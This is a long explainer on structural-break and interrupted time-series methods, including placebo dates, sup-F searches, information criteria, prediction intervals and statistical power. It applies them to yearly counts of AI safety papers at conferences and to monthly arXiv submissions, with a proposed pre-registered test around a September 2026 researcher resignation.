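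The reply makes it likely that adopters became somewhat more productive, but by much less than the first analysis suggested. The 17% comes from a comparison with no control group, so other changes between 2022 and 2024 could have contributed to it. The 7% is probably too low, because some scientists in the comparison group adopted language models later. Kusumegi and colleagues repeat that none of their estimates is causal, since scientists who adopt a new tool early may differ from the rest.

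A study of AI safety could easily make the same mistake. If an analyst dates a university's move into AI safety to its first safety paper, its safety output will appear to rise after that date, even if its researchers had been writing such papers at the same low rate for years. The date of a grant or of the founding of a research centre would be much safer. Contaldi avoids the problem by using calendar dates that are the same for every author, but therefore learns nothing about individual adopters.

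### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which nothing relevant happened. Analysts test such dates to see how often their method finds an effect anyway. The original calculations below apply the level-shift test to the safety share at every starting year that leaves at least two data points on each side.

| New period starts | Estimated change in level | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | falls to 0.54 times | 0.046 |
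| 2022 | falls to 0.69 times | 0.35 |
| 2023 | rises to 1.2 times | 0.64 |
| 2024 | rises to 2.1 times | 0.02 |
| 2025 | rises to 1.3 times | 0.52 |

The 2024 result is the strongest, but the test also finds a significant drop of almost half in 2021, when the share actually fell only from 0.71% to 0.66%. The test overstates the drop because the 2024 jump makes the trend line steeper for all years, so the shares for 2019 and 2020 look too high compared with that line.

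The usual way to avoid this is to run placebo tests only on data from before the suspected break. With data up to 2023, the placebo p-values are 0.22 for 2021 and 0.83 for 2022, so the false collapse disappears. But this leaves only two placebo dates, with five data points between them, far too few to estimate how often the method gives false alarms. Placebo dates are much more useful for monthly series.

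### Writing the test down first

The best protection is to choose the event date, lag, form of the break and baseline before the data exist, and to publish the plan somewhere that records the publication date. The study of em-dashes in medical preprints did this, so readers could be sure that nobody had moved the event date to improve the result.

A written plan matters more now that analysts can try alternatives so quickly. Contaldi had an AI agent collect the data, run all the statistics and draft the paper in under four hours. He estimates that this work would normally take at least a week. An agent could test the safety share with every combination of date, lag, form and baseline in minutes, and a reader would see only the combination the analyst chose to publish.

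It is too late to write such a plan for ChatGPT, because everyone has seen the data. The next best option is Christiano's suggestion that analysts state the rule they used to pick the date and use critical values that account for it. The sup-F test does this for the rule "take the date with the largest Chow statistic".

For more recent events, there is still time to choose the date before seeing the data. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Hopkins (2026) reports in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Coxon's post received 104 million views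 within a day.

This resignation is famous because public attention rose, so an analyst can't use it to test whether resignations raise attention. An analyst can still use it to test whether a surge of attention leads to more safety research, since most of the papers it might inspire do not exist yet.

The conference table would be a poor choice for this test. A line fitted to all eight years of the safety share predicts 21% for 2028, with a 95% prediction interval from 9% to 50%, so half of all accepted papers would have to be about safety before the test found a break. A monthly series has more data and a shorter delay. The plan might look like this:

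| Choice | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Event date | 8 September 2026 |
| Series | Safety papers as a percentage of all arXiv preprints in the main machine-learning categories, by month, with one unchanged search |
| Baseline | Constant percentage growth, fitted to the 36 months from September 2023 to August 2026 |
| Lag | Six months, so the new period starts in March 2027 |
| Form | Level shift, measured as the average gap from the baseline over 12 months |
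| End | February 2028, whatever the result looks like by then |
| Placebo dates | The same procedure for every month from January 2023 to March 2025 |

The lag leaves out autumn 2026, whose counts the analyst may already have seen. Using a percentage should remove most of the effect of arXiv's new limit on submissions, which began three weeks after the resignation. The placebo dates stop in March 2025 so that their 12-month periods end before the resignation.

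If the gap after September 2026 is larger than the gaps at all 27 placebo dates, it ranks first of 28, which would happen by chance about 3.6% of the time. A rank of first or second would happen about 7% of the time, so the plan should say that only first place counts as a break. These percentages are approximate because neighbouring placebo dates share most of their months, so the 27 gaps are far from independent. The test is also strict because some placebo periods include the real rise of 2023 and 2024, so the new gap would have to be larger than any gap from the field's fastest growth on record.

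The plan may need to change, for example if researchers start using new terms that the search misses. The analyst should then publish results from both the original and revised plans, and explain why the revised one seems better.

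## Searching for the break date openly

An analyst who has already seen a series can test every possible break date and account for the search when judging the result. Looking at the chart first then doesn't matter, because the method already allows for a date chosen from the data.

### The largest Chow statistic

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed computing the Chow statistic at every allowed date and keeping the largest. Econometricians call the result the sup-F or Quandt likelihood ratio statistic. The date that produces it is the estimated break date.

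The ordinary F thresholds are too low for this statistic, as Christiano's simulations of GNP showed, and Donald Andrews published general replacements in 1993. Zivot gives some of them for a search that leaves out 15% of the data at each end. On a scale that multiplies F by the number of coefficients, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.85 with one coefficient and from 18.3 to 27.03 with ten.

The method works well when a break is large and sudden. Zivot simulated 200 observations with a shift after the 100th, and the largest F was 377, at observation 101. In a series without a break, the largest F was 2.87. But in a series whose slope wandered at random, the largest F was 113, at observation 77, although nothing in particular had happened there. *Nonstationarity II*, part of an online econometrics textbook, also warns that the test rejects stability when a relationship changes slowly.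 A large sup-F is therefore evidence of a change, but not that the change was sudden.

A search that treats the break date as unknown can still find breaks in real data. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, accepted Christiano's argument and searched this way in the postwar output of seven rich countries. Output in three of them looked like random growth whose average rate fell in the early 1970s. Japan was the only country where the data favoured a steady trend with one shift over random growth.

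Andrews's thresholds come from large-sample theory, which may be inaccurate even with 200 observations. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model of quarterly US GDP with data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72, for a p-value of 0.008. He then used a bootstrap, generating at least 1,000 artificial series with no break and running the whole search on each. These series kept the real explanatory variables, and their random errors were scaled to match the real ones. The p-value rose to 0.106. Hansen concludes that the usual version of the test finds far too many breaks in small samples.

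Andrews's theory assumes that explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level, but the explanatory variable in a trend line is time, which only goes up. For a short growth series, simulating the search, as Christiano did, is safer than using a published table.

### Why dates near the ends are excluded

Near either end of a series, one of the two lines has very few points to fit. One or two unusual values can then determine its slope and cause the test to falsely detect a new trend. Andrews's usual rule is to search only the middle 70% of the data.

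The safety share has eight yearly points, and 15% of that is just over one, so the rule would allow a line fitted to only two points. A straight line always fits two points exactly, which makes the squared error on that side zero. If the new period starts in 2021, the earlier line passes exactly through 2019 and 2020 and F is 3.5, compared with 1.3 if it starts a year later. Most of that difference comes from the exact fit.

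Requiring three points on each side avoids this, but the search can't find a break that starts in 2025 or 2026. Hansen describes a test that Andrews designed to detect breaks in the last few observations. It compares the errors at the end of the series with those in every earlier run of the same length. With eight points, there are too few earlier runs for this to work.

Three dates remain. The original calculations below use the logarithm of the safety share for 2019 to 2026.

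| New line starts | Points before and after | F | p-value for this date alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 and 5 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 2023 | 4 and 4 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 2024 | 5 and 3 | 4.7 | 0.09 |

The sup-F statistic is 4.7, and the best break falls between 2023 and 2024. Multiplying the p-value for that break, 0.09, by the three dates tested gives an upper bound of 0.27 on the p-value for the whole search. The tests share data, so the true value is lower, but it can't be below 0.09. The search therefore gives little reason to reject a single growth rate with noise around it.

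### Several breaks at once

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to any number of breaks in 1998. Their approach works roughly as follows:

1. Choose the shortest period allowed between breaks and the largest number of breaks to consider.
2. For each number of breaks, find the dates that make the total squared error around all the separate lines as small as possible.
3. Test whether the best model with one or more breaks fits better than a model with none, using thresholds that allow for the search.
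4. If it does, test whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would, and stop when it doesn't. Alternatively, choose the number of breaks with a criterion such as BIC.

Checking every combination of dates separately would take far too long with many breaks. But each combination is made up of segments, and a series of *T* points has at most *T*(*T* + 1)/2 segments, so the computer can fit each segment once and then find the combination that fits the series best. Casini and Perron (2018) say in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that estimating more than two breaks takes hardly longer than estimating two.

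Allowing for several breaks matters because they can offset each other. If a series falls and later rises back, its averages before and after a single date may be similar. *Estimation of Models with One Structural Change*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example from monthly data on the gap between forward and current exchange rates. The test for one break gave a statistic of only 0.54, while the test for two gave 14.65, a highly significant result. The step-by-step procedure starts by looking for one break, so it found none, while BIC chose five.

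The safety share can't have a second break under these rules, because three periods of three years need nine points.

### How precisely the data can date a break

More years of data don't necessarily make the estimated date of a break more precise, because only the observations near the break help to locate it. The size of the change matters much more. For a shift in the average, the likely error in the date is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so doubling the shift cuts the error to about a quarter.

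The standard confidence interval, also Bai's work, is too narrow when the break is small. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative that is more reliable but often very wide. Hansen calculated both 90% intervals for GDP:

| Possible break | Best date | Bai's interval | Elliott and Müller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP forecasting model | late 1980 | spring 1979 to spring 1982 | spring 1981 to spring 2011 |
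| Variability of GDP | late 1983 | spring to late 1983 | late 1980 to late 1993 |

The Elliott–Müller interval for the forecasting model covers thirty years and doesn't contain the best date, which is consistent with the bootstrap finding no clear break. The interval for variability is 13 years wide, although the evidence for that break is strong. Casini and Perron say that no method yet gives intervals that are both reliable and reasonably short for breaks of all sizes.

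An analyst who reports "a break in November 2022" should therefore also report the interval, since it may include several other events.

### BIC and AICc

Information criteria score each model by its fit, with a penalty for every estimated parameter. They can compare models that the Chow test can't, such as a trend with a break and a trend with autocorrelated errors. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes these as rival explanations of the same data and warns against choosing between them by fit alone, because models with more parameters tend to fit noise.

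The Bayesian information criterion is:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted model, *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *n* is the number of data points. For least-squares lines with normally distributed errors, this becomes, apart from a constant that is the same for every model:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

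The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces the penalty *k* ln *n* with 2*k*. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that AIC often finds far too many breaks in practice. Both criteria rest on large-sample theory, and *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) mentions a corrected version of AIC, called AICc, for small samples:

AICc = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

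Lower scores are better. A single line fitted to the safety share has three parameters: its height, its slope and the size of the scatter. Two lines have six: two heights, two slopes, the break date and the size of the scatter.

| | One line | Two lines, split at 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (RSS) | 0.4077 | 0.1223 |
| Parameters (*k*) | 3 | 6 |
| Fit, *n* ln(RSS/*n*) | −23.81 | −33.45 |
| BIC penalty | 6.24 | 12.48 |
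| **BIC** | **−17.57** | **−20.97** |
| AICc penalty | 12 | 96 |
| **AICc** | **−11.81** | **62.55** |

The model with a break scores 3.4 points better on BIC but 74 points worse on AICc than the model without one. Both criteria use the same squared errors, so the difference comes entirely from their penalties.

BIC's penalty is too weak here. It is ln 8, or 2.08, per parameter, hardly more than AIC's 2. BIC therefore selects two lines whenever they cut the squared error by a factor of more than 8^(3/8), or 2.2, which is an F of only 2.4. In a series of eight points without a break, that would happen 21% of the time at a single date fixed in advance, and between 21% and 63% of the time after a search over three dates.

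AICc has the opposite problem. The denominator of its last term is *n* − *k* − 1, which for two lines is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, so the penalty is very large. Two lines would have to cut the squared error by a factor of about 36,000 to overcome the difference in penalties. An improvement that large is not realistic, so AICc would have rejected a break whatever happened to AI safety in 2024.

It is also debatable how many parameters the break date should count as. Hansen (2009) shows, for a related criterion, that the right penalty for a searched date depends on quantities the analyst doesn't know. If the date isn't counted, BIC's margin in favor of the break rises to 5.5 points and AICc's margin against it falls to 18, so each criterion still favors the same model. Neither criterion adds much to the sup-F result.

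Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested BIC on simulated series of 10 to 50 points, each containing one to three jumps in its average. For a single jump, BIC chose the right number of breaks at least 80% of the time only when the series had at least 30 points and the jump was at least twice the scatter. With 20 points or fewer, it fell short of 80% even when the jump was five times the scatter.

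Li concludes that BIC is conservative and that its errors are mostly missed breaks. But every simulated series contained at least one break, so the study can't show how often BIC finds a break in a series that has none. Li also reports that in series of 18 points the method detected every change at least three times as large as the scatter. Yet when a series had two breaks five times as large as the scatter, BIC chose the right number of breaks only 75% of the time. This suggests that many of its mistakes were extra breaks, which fits the calculation above.

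### A long series: monthly submissions to arXiv

The same methods are much more informative with monthly data. Contaldi applied them to 201 months of submissions to arXiv, from January 2010 to September 2026. He left out October, which was incomplete and was also the first month of arXiv's cap on submissions. His model is:

ln *N*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + Σ *cⱼ*(*t* − *τⱼ*)₊ + month effects + weekday effect + ε

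*N*(*t*) is the number of submissions in a month. The term (*t* − *τⱼ*)₊ is the time since break *j* and equals zero before it, so each break changes the line's slope without making the line jump. Eleven month effects capture the yearly pattern, such as busy and quiet parts of the academic year. The weekday effect accounts for months having between 20 and 23 working days. Including it lowers BIC by 65, more than many of the breaks in the study do.

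Contaldi fixed two bends by hand, in April 2020 and April 2021, to absorb the rise and fall of submissions during the pandemic. He then tested every month, and every pair of months, as the date of further breaks and kept the combination with the lowest BIC. He reports the uncertainty in each date as the range of months with a BIC within 2 points of the lowest.

The errors are mildly autocorrelated, with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 between successive months, so Contaldi recalculated BIC with a smaller number of independent months:

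*n*_eff = *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

This reduces the 201 months to about 131.

| Breaks allowed after the pandemic | Best dates | Change in BIC | Change with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Turn of 2022–2023 | −83 | −52 |
| Two | Mid-2022, and December 2025 to February 2026 | a further −41 | a further −25 |
| Three | Any date from January 2023 to November 2025 | at least +4 | |

In the model with one break, growth speeds up from about 9% to 16% a year, and the break coincides with the release of ChatGPT. That match disappears when the model allows a second break. This happens because a single break that has to account for changes in both 2022 and 2026 can fit best at a date between them.

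This is a known weakness of searching for breaks one at a time. When the average of a series shifts several times, a search for one break will find one of the true dates if there is enough data. Casini and Perron point out that this guarantee fails for breaks in a linear trend, like those in Contaldi's model. An analyst of a growth series should therefore estimate the dates together and check whether each one moves when the model allows another break.

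The 2022 break could reflect the recovery after the pandemic, but there may not have been a break at all. Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers listed under computer science grew 24% a year and all others 8.1%. When a fast-growing series is added to a slow one, the total speeds up even if both grow at constant rates. Suppose one field starts with 100 papers and grows 8% a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 24%. Their combined growth rises from 9.5% in the first year to 16% after about 17 years, when the two fields are the same size. A search that allows only straight lines with bends could report a break in this smooth curve. Contaldi's counts by field begin in January 2022, so they can't show whether computer science sped up that year or had already been growing that fast.

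The evidence for the break in the winter of 2025–2026 is much stronger. Leaving out September 2026, the record month, does not move the break, and BIC still improves by 20 points, or 12 with the correction. The break is also large, with submissions from January to September 2026 running 28–34% above the 2010–2022 growth path, depending on where between 2005 and 2015 the fitted window starts. By contrast, moving the start of the window by one year changed the safety share's excess from about two times to five.

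A standard sup-F search usually excludes break dates in the last 15% of the data. Here that would have ruled out every date after about March 2024, including this break. Contaldi had good reason to include recent months, since they were the point of the study, but only seven to nine months of data follow the break, which is too few to show whether faster growth will last.

From December 2025, arXiv papers without a computer science listing ran 17% above their earlier trend, and mathematics papers ran 27% above theirs. The categories for artificial intelligence and language processing showed no break in 2026. Safety papers' share of all arXiv submissions would therefore be lower in 2026 partly because mathematicians are submitting more.

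### "Phase transitions" in AI research

Contaldi's study defines a break as a change in the growth rate. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) use a looser definition in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They counted topics in 80,814 papers from five AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and argue that major topics, such as large language models and diffusion models, stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. They call this a topical phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes in physical systems, and say it differs in kind from steady compounding growth.

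To test whether such surges can be predicted, they used a rule that a computer could apply to every topic: a topic "explodes" if its highest yearly count in 2023–2025 is at least three times its 2022 count. They fixed this rule before scoring any topic, which is good practice, but smooth exponential growth can satisfy it. A topic that grows at a constant 45% a year is 3.05 times as large after three years. The invented field from earlier, which grows at 40% a year, would reach 2.74 times its 2022 count and fall just short of the threshold.

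The rule is even easier to satisfy because the conferences were also growing. A relative threshold still depends on the field's overall growth, although Khanbayov and Kurban say it doesn't. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, or 2.27 times as many. A topic that kept the same share of papers would be most of the way to qualifying as an explosion, and one whose share rose by 10% a year would qualify.

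Safety papers at the three conferences in the main example rose from 26 in 2020 to 101 in 2023, a factor of 3.9. Under the same rule, AI safety would have exploded before the 2024 jump that the Chow test was meant to detect.

The paper's example of smooth growth is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Papers on it rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, about 31% a year. The conferences grew 30% a year over that period, so reinforcement learning roughly kept its share, going from 5.6% to 6.1%. The comparison shows that some topics grew much faster than the conferences and reinforcement learning didn't. It can't show that the fast ones grew abruptly, because a topic can also outgrow the conferences at a steady rate. Khanbayov and Kurban say that reinforcement learning has no statistically identifiable turning point, but they don't report a test for one.

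Their prediction rule looks for new topics that are growing quickly and have spread to several conferences. In 2022 it flagged 71 of 223 topics, and 19 of those (27%) later exploded, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The rule is useful for choosing which topics to watch, but this result doesn't show that the growth came in jumps, because a topic already growing quickly is likely to triple even if its growth rate never changes. The rule also missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold and is the largest area of safety research in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers.

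The growth in papers on language models may still have had a real break. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models in their keywords, at most 3.9% of that year's papers. In 2023 there were 944, or 7.8%, and in 2025 there were 3,720, or 18.8%. The share at least doubled from 2022 to 2023, which the growth of the conferences can't explain. A test of whether the growth rate changed could fit a log-linear trend to the share, search openly for the break date and compare the result with simulated series that have no break.

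## Short series and a handful of events

Searching openly for a break date controls false alarms, but it can't add information to a short series. With eight yearly points, even a large change may not stand out from the scatter. The prediction interval around an extended trend line shows how large a change has to be to stand out.

### What a short baseline costs

A trend line can mispredict a future year for three reasons. A derivation from Queen Mary University of London adds them up for any straight-line fit:

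- The new year will have its own scatter around the true line, with variance σ².
- The height of the fitted line at the midpoint of the data is only an estimate. Its variance is σ²/*n* for *n* points.
- The slope is also an estimate, and its error grows with distance from the midpoint. It adds σ²(*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*, where *x* is the predicted year, *x̄* is the midpoint, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the fitted years from the midpoint.

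These errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the prediction error = σ²(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*)

Nobody knows σ², so analysts replace it with *s*², the squared error around the line divided by the number of spare data points, *n* − 2. The 95% interval is then:

prediction ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*)

The multiplier *t* is 1.96 with unlimited data and increases as the number of spare data points falls. The original calculations below apply the formula to the logarithm of the safety share and convert the results back to percentages.

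| | Line fitted to 2019–2022 | Line fitted to 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter, *s* | 0.241 | 0.201 |
| 1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S* for 2024 | 1 + 0.25 + 2.45 = 3.70 | 1 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 2.10 |
| Multiplier, *t* | 4.30 | 3.18 |
| Margin on the log scale | 1.99 | 0.93 |
| Predicted share in 2024 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 95% interval | 0.25% to 14% | 0.8% to 5.1% |

The actual share was 4.15%, inside both intervals. To be visible in its first year, a jump must exceed a factor of e^0.93, or about 2.5, with the five-point line and 7.3 with the four-point line. An analyst whose baseline must end before the release of ChatGPT has only four points, and by 2026 their interval runs from 0.2% to 57%.

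Most of that width comes from having so few points. If the analyst knew the true line and knew that the true scatter was 0.241, any share more than 1.6 times the prediction would stand out. Estimating the line raises the threshold to 2.5 times, mainly because a small error in the slope adds up over the three and a half years between the midpoint of the fitted years and 2024. Estimating the scatter as well, with only two degrees of freedom, raises it to 7.3 times.

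The formula also assumes normally distributed errors, and four points are too few to check this. Prediction intervals depend strongly on that assumption, according to Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*. Like the Chow test, the formula assumes equal scatter in every year, which is wrong for the safety share.

Poisson regression, which treats small counts as noisier, gives a much narrower interval. Fitted to 2019–2022, it predicts a 2024 share of 1.6%, with a range of 0.9% to 3.0%, which excludes the actual 4.15%. But this range assumes that counting noise is the only source of scatter and that the field's true growth rate was constant. The four points are consistent with constant growth, but also with growth that varied a good deal. The right interval is probably somewhere between the two, and whether it includes 4.15% depends on how much the true growth rate varies, which the series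 is too short to test.

### The ranking limit

An analyst can avoid assumptions about the shape of the errors with a permutation test, which ranks the yearly changes. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) defines the test's p-value as the probability, across all reassignments of the event, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. With one event in one series, reassigning the event means supposing it happened in a different year.

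The safety share has seven yearly changes, and the largest came in 2024. If every year was equally likely to have the largest change, 2024 would have it one time in seven, so the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. The test uses only the rank of the change, so the p-value would be the same even if the share had risen a hundredfold in 2024. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 20 changes, which the conference table will have in 2039.

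Naming two years in advance lowers the smallest possible p-value. Seven changes form 21 pairs, so the pair with the largest total has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Suppose an analyst in late 2022 had predicted that ChatGPT would affect growth in 2023 and 2024. The log changes in those years add up to 1.46, and only 2020 and 2024 have a larger total, 1.76. The predicted pair would have ranked second of 21, with a p-value of 0.095.

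The pair that ranks above it includes 2020, when the count rose from 9 papers to 26. Counting noise alone gives that change a typical error of about 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the 2024 change. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) describes the same problem in comparisons between American states, where figures for populous states tend to vary less, so ranking them against small states distorts the test. In the safety share, chance alone is more likely to put an early year with few papers at the top of the ranking than a late year with many. The ranking therefore understates the evidence for a break in 2024, though it is hard to say by how much.

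### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. The table gives the power of the five-point prediction interval to detect a break in 2024 from that year's share alone. These original calculations assume normal errors and a true scatter equal to the estimate, 0.20.

| True effect on the 2024 share | Chance of detecting it |
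|---|---|
| 1.3 times (growth speeds up from 40% to 80%) | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 38% |
| 3 times | 71% |
| 3.5 times | 81% |

Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%. To reach that here, an event would have to multiply safety's share of machine learning by about three and a half in one year. A doubling of the growth rate would transform the field within a few years, but it would almost certainly go unnoticed at first.

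Failing to find a break is therefore weak evidence that the old trend continued. Suppose an analyst thinks a doubling and no change are equally likely, and the test then finds no break. The test finds no break 95% of the time if there was no change and 62% of the time if the share doubled. The probability of no change rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.62), or about 60%.

The 2024 share was 2.04 times the prediction, which is more informative than whether the break was statistically significant. A result that far from the trend line is about six times as probable after a doubling as after no change. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence for a break, because doubling became an obvious alternative only once the data were known. Still, an analyst who reports only "no significant break" would be treating evidence for a break as evidence against one.

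*Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* reports that few published interrupted time-series studies discuss their statistical power. Even long series can have too little power to detect a change. Many economists believe that American productivity growth sped up around 1995. *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* (Elliott and Müller, 2008) examines 136 quarters of data, in which growth averaged 1.1 percentage points higher after late 1995 than before. A test did not reject stable growth even at the 10% level, because quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The economists may be wrong, or the test may have missed a real change.

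Rules of thumb for the minimum number of data points vary a lot. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, cites a Cochrane review group that accepts health studies with three points on each side of the event, while other guidance sets the minimum at eight or ten. The safety share has five points before 2024 and three after, so it meets only the loosest rule.

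Linden then simulated 10,000 series for each combination of length, effect and autocorrelation. With 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a level shift had to be about three times the size of the random shocks to be detected 80% of the time. Series of 10 points consistently gave unreliable estimates. For the safety share, a shift of three times the scatter is about a 1.8-fold jump, so twenty years of data might have been enough to detect the apparent doubling in 2024.

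One objection is that a few points can be enough if each is very precise. In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) simulated test scores of pupils whose schools closed during the pandemic. The power to detect a sudden drop depended mostly on the number of pupils, and the power to detect a change in slope depended on the number of time points. For effects equal to 30% of the earlier slope, detecting the drop required 1,100 pupils and at least 12 time points, and detecting the slope change required 500 pupils and eight time points.

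The thousands of papers that the conferences accept each year reduce only the counting noise in the safety share. If a large funder withdraws or the conferences become stricter about safety papers, the change affects every paper that year, and counting more of them doesn't average out the shock. Only more years of data can show how large such shocks usually are.

### Breaks near the end of a series

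People most want to know about recent breaks, which are also the hardest to establish. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) tested for recent changes in Canadian output per worker, using the data as Statistics Canada originally published them each quarter. This let him repeat the test with exactly the data an analyst would have had at each date from 1990 to 2009.

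The evidence for breaks kept changing. Strong evidence of a break in early 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a revision of the GDP figures removed it. Evidence that appeared in 2006 was gone within a year. Revisions also added evidence, especially for the 1990s, where the final data show breaks that the original data did not. The revisions were about as large as the growth rates. After correcting for the number of dates he had tested, van Norden found significant evidence in only two periods, the start of 2001 and the end of 2008.

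Estimates for the United States were no steadier. One model, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York updated regularly, estimated the probability that the economy had been in a low-growth state in early 2006. The estimate was well under 10% in September 2006, over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% 15 months later.

Detecting a change in growth also takes time. Canadian productivity grew about 1.4% a year. In van Norden's simulations, analysts needed about six quarters for an even chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about five years for a 50% increase. These figures assume that the analysts already knew the correct date to test.

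Analysts could try to speed this up by running the ordinary sup-F search closer to the end of the data, but van Norden shows that this produces more false alarms. With 652 monthly observations, a search that left out 15% at each end gave false alarms 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Leaving out only 5% raised the rate to about 9%. With 120 observations, the rate was about 9% even when he left out 20%. The search's reliability depends on the number of observations after the break rather than their percentage of the series, and the safety share has three after the start of 2024.

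The same delay appears when the level-shift test for 2024 is run on the safety share as each new year arrives.

| Data available up to | Estimated jump in 2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0 times | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 2.1 times | 0.04 |
| 2026 | 2.1 times | 0.02 |

The estimated jump hardly changes, but the result is not significant until a year later. All three p-values are too low, because the date and form of the break came from looking at the data.

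Revisions to the counts could change the conclusion just as easily. The next table shows how the five-point prediction for 2024 changes when the 2019 count again varies by three papers.

| Safety papers in 2019 | Predicted share in 2024 | 95% interval | Is the actual 4.15% inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4% | 0.6% to 10% | Yes |
| 9 (actual) | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 1.8% | 0.9% to 3.8% | No |

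Three papers from 2019 are enough to decide whether the 2024 share counts as a break.

### The candidate events

Even if the series clearly contained a break, an analyst would still have to decide which event to connect it with. These are the events that people most often mention:

| Event | Date | Expected effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI | 2–5 January 2015 | More |
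| OpenAI releases GPT-3 | June 2020 | More |
| FTX files for bankruptcy | 11 November 2022 | Less |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | More |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | More |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | March 2023 | More |
| Statement on the risk of extinction from AI | 30 May 2023 | More |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | More |

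The conference table starts too late to test whether the two earliest events changed growth. The Puerto Rico meeting, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes as an attempt to identify promising research directions, took place four years before the table begins. *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the start of increasing growth to 2016, which fits the meeting well, but one matching date is weak evidence. GPT-3 came out after only one complete year of the table's data, which is too little for a baseline.

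The other six events all fall within twelve months. FTX filed for bankruptcy on a Friday (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). The staff of the FTX Future Fund had resigned the day before, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI launched ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

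*OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) covered the next model in mid-March, and the pause letter followed within weeks. At the end of May, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) announced a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments met at Bletchley just under a year after the bankruptcy.

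These events are nearly indistinguishable in yearly data. The conferences had chosen their 2022 papers before the first event, and most of the 2024 papers came after the last. Only the 2023 data point falls in between, and one point is not enough to separate six events.

The FTX collapse and ChatGPT are the hardest pair to separate. They happened in the same month, so their on-off variables are identical in every row of a yearly table, and a regression can estimate only their combined effect. ChatGPT alone could have caused the share to grow about 2.1-fold in 2024, or it could have tripled the share while the loss of FTX money cut it by 30%, since 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Both explanations fit every point equally well, so no test can distinguish them. If the loss of FTX money did hold research back, an analyst who ignores it will underestimate ChatGPT's effect.

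Two shocks can be hard to separate even when they are months apart. Dutch schools closed twice, in March and December 2020, and van Leeuwen and colleagues had only one round of tests between the closures. They used the mathematics scores of about 42,600 pupils in one cohort to estimate how much pupils' rate of learning changed after the first closure.

| Model | Change in the rate of learning (standard error) |
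|---|---|
| One break | −7.3 (0.1) |
| Separate drop for the second closure | −1.5 (0.4) |
| One break, with a curved trend | +24.8 (0.3) |
| Separate drop and a curved trend | +38.5 (0.5) |

The standard errors are tiny because there are so many pupils, but the estimates range from a slowdown to a large acceleration. Part of the increase in the two models with a curved trend only offsets the curve's flattening, but van Leeuwen and colleagues still call the results unstable. They suggest that the models estimate too many quantities from only three time points after the first closure. A second cohort gave steadier results until the researchers combined both additions. A regression on the safety share with separate terms for GPT-4, the open letters and Bletchley would have the same problem, without a large sample to make the estimates look precise.

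### What would separate them

Monthly data would help with some of the events. *Impact of a double catastrophe, war and COVID-19, on health service utilization* studied a hospital in Tigray, Ethiopia, through the pandemic and then a war. The data covered 33 months before the pandemic, seven during it and eight during the war, enough to fit a separate line to each period. Yearly data would have put most of both shocks into a single point.

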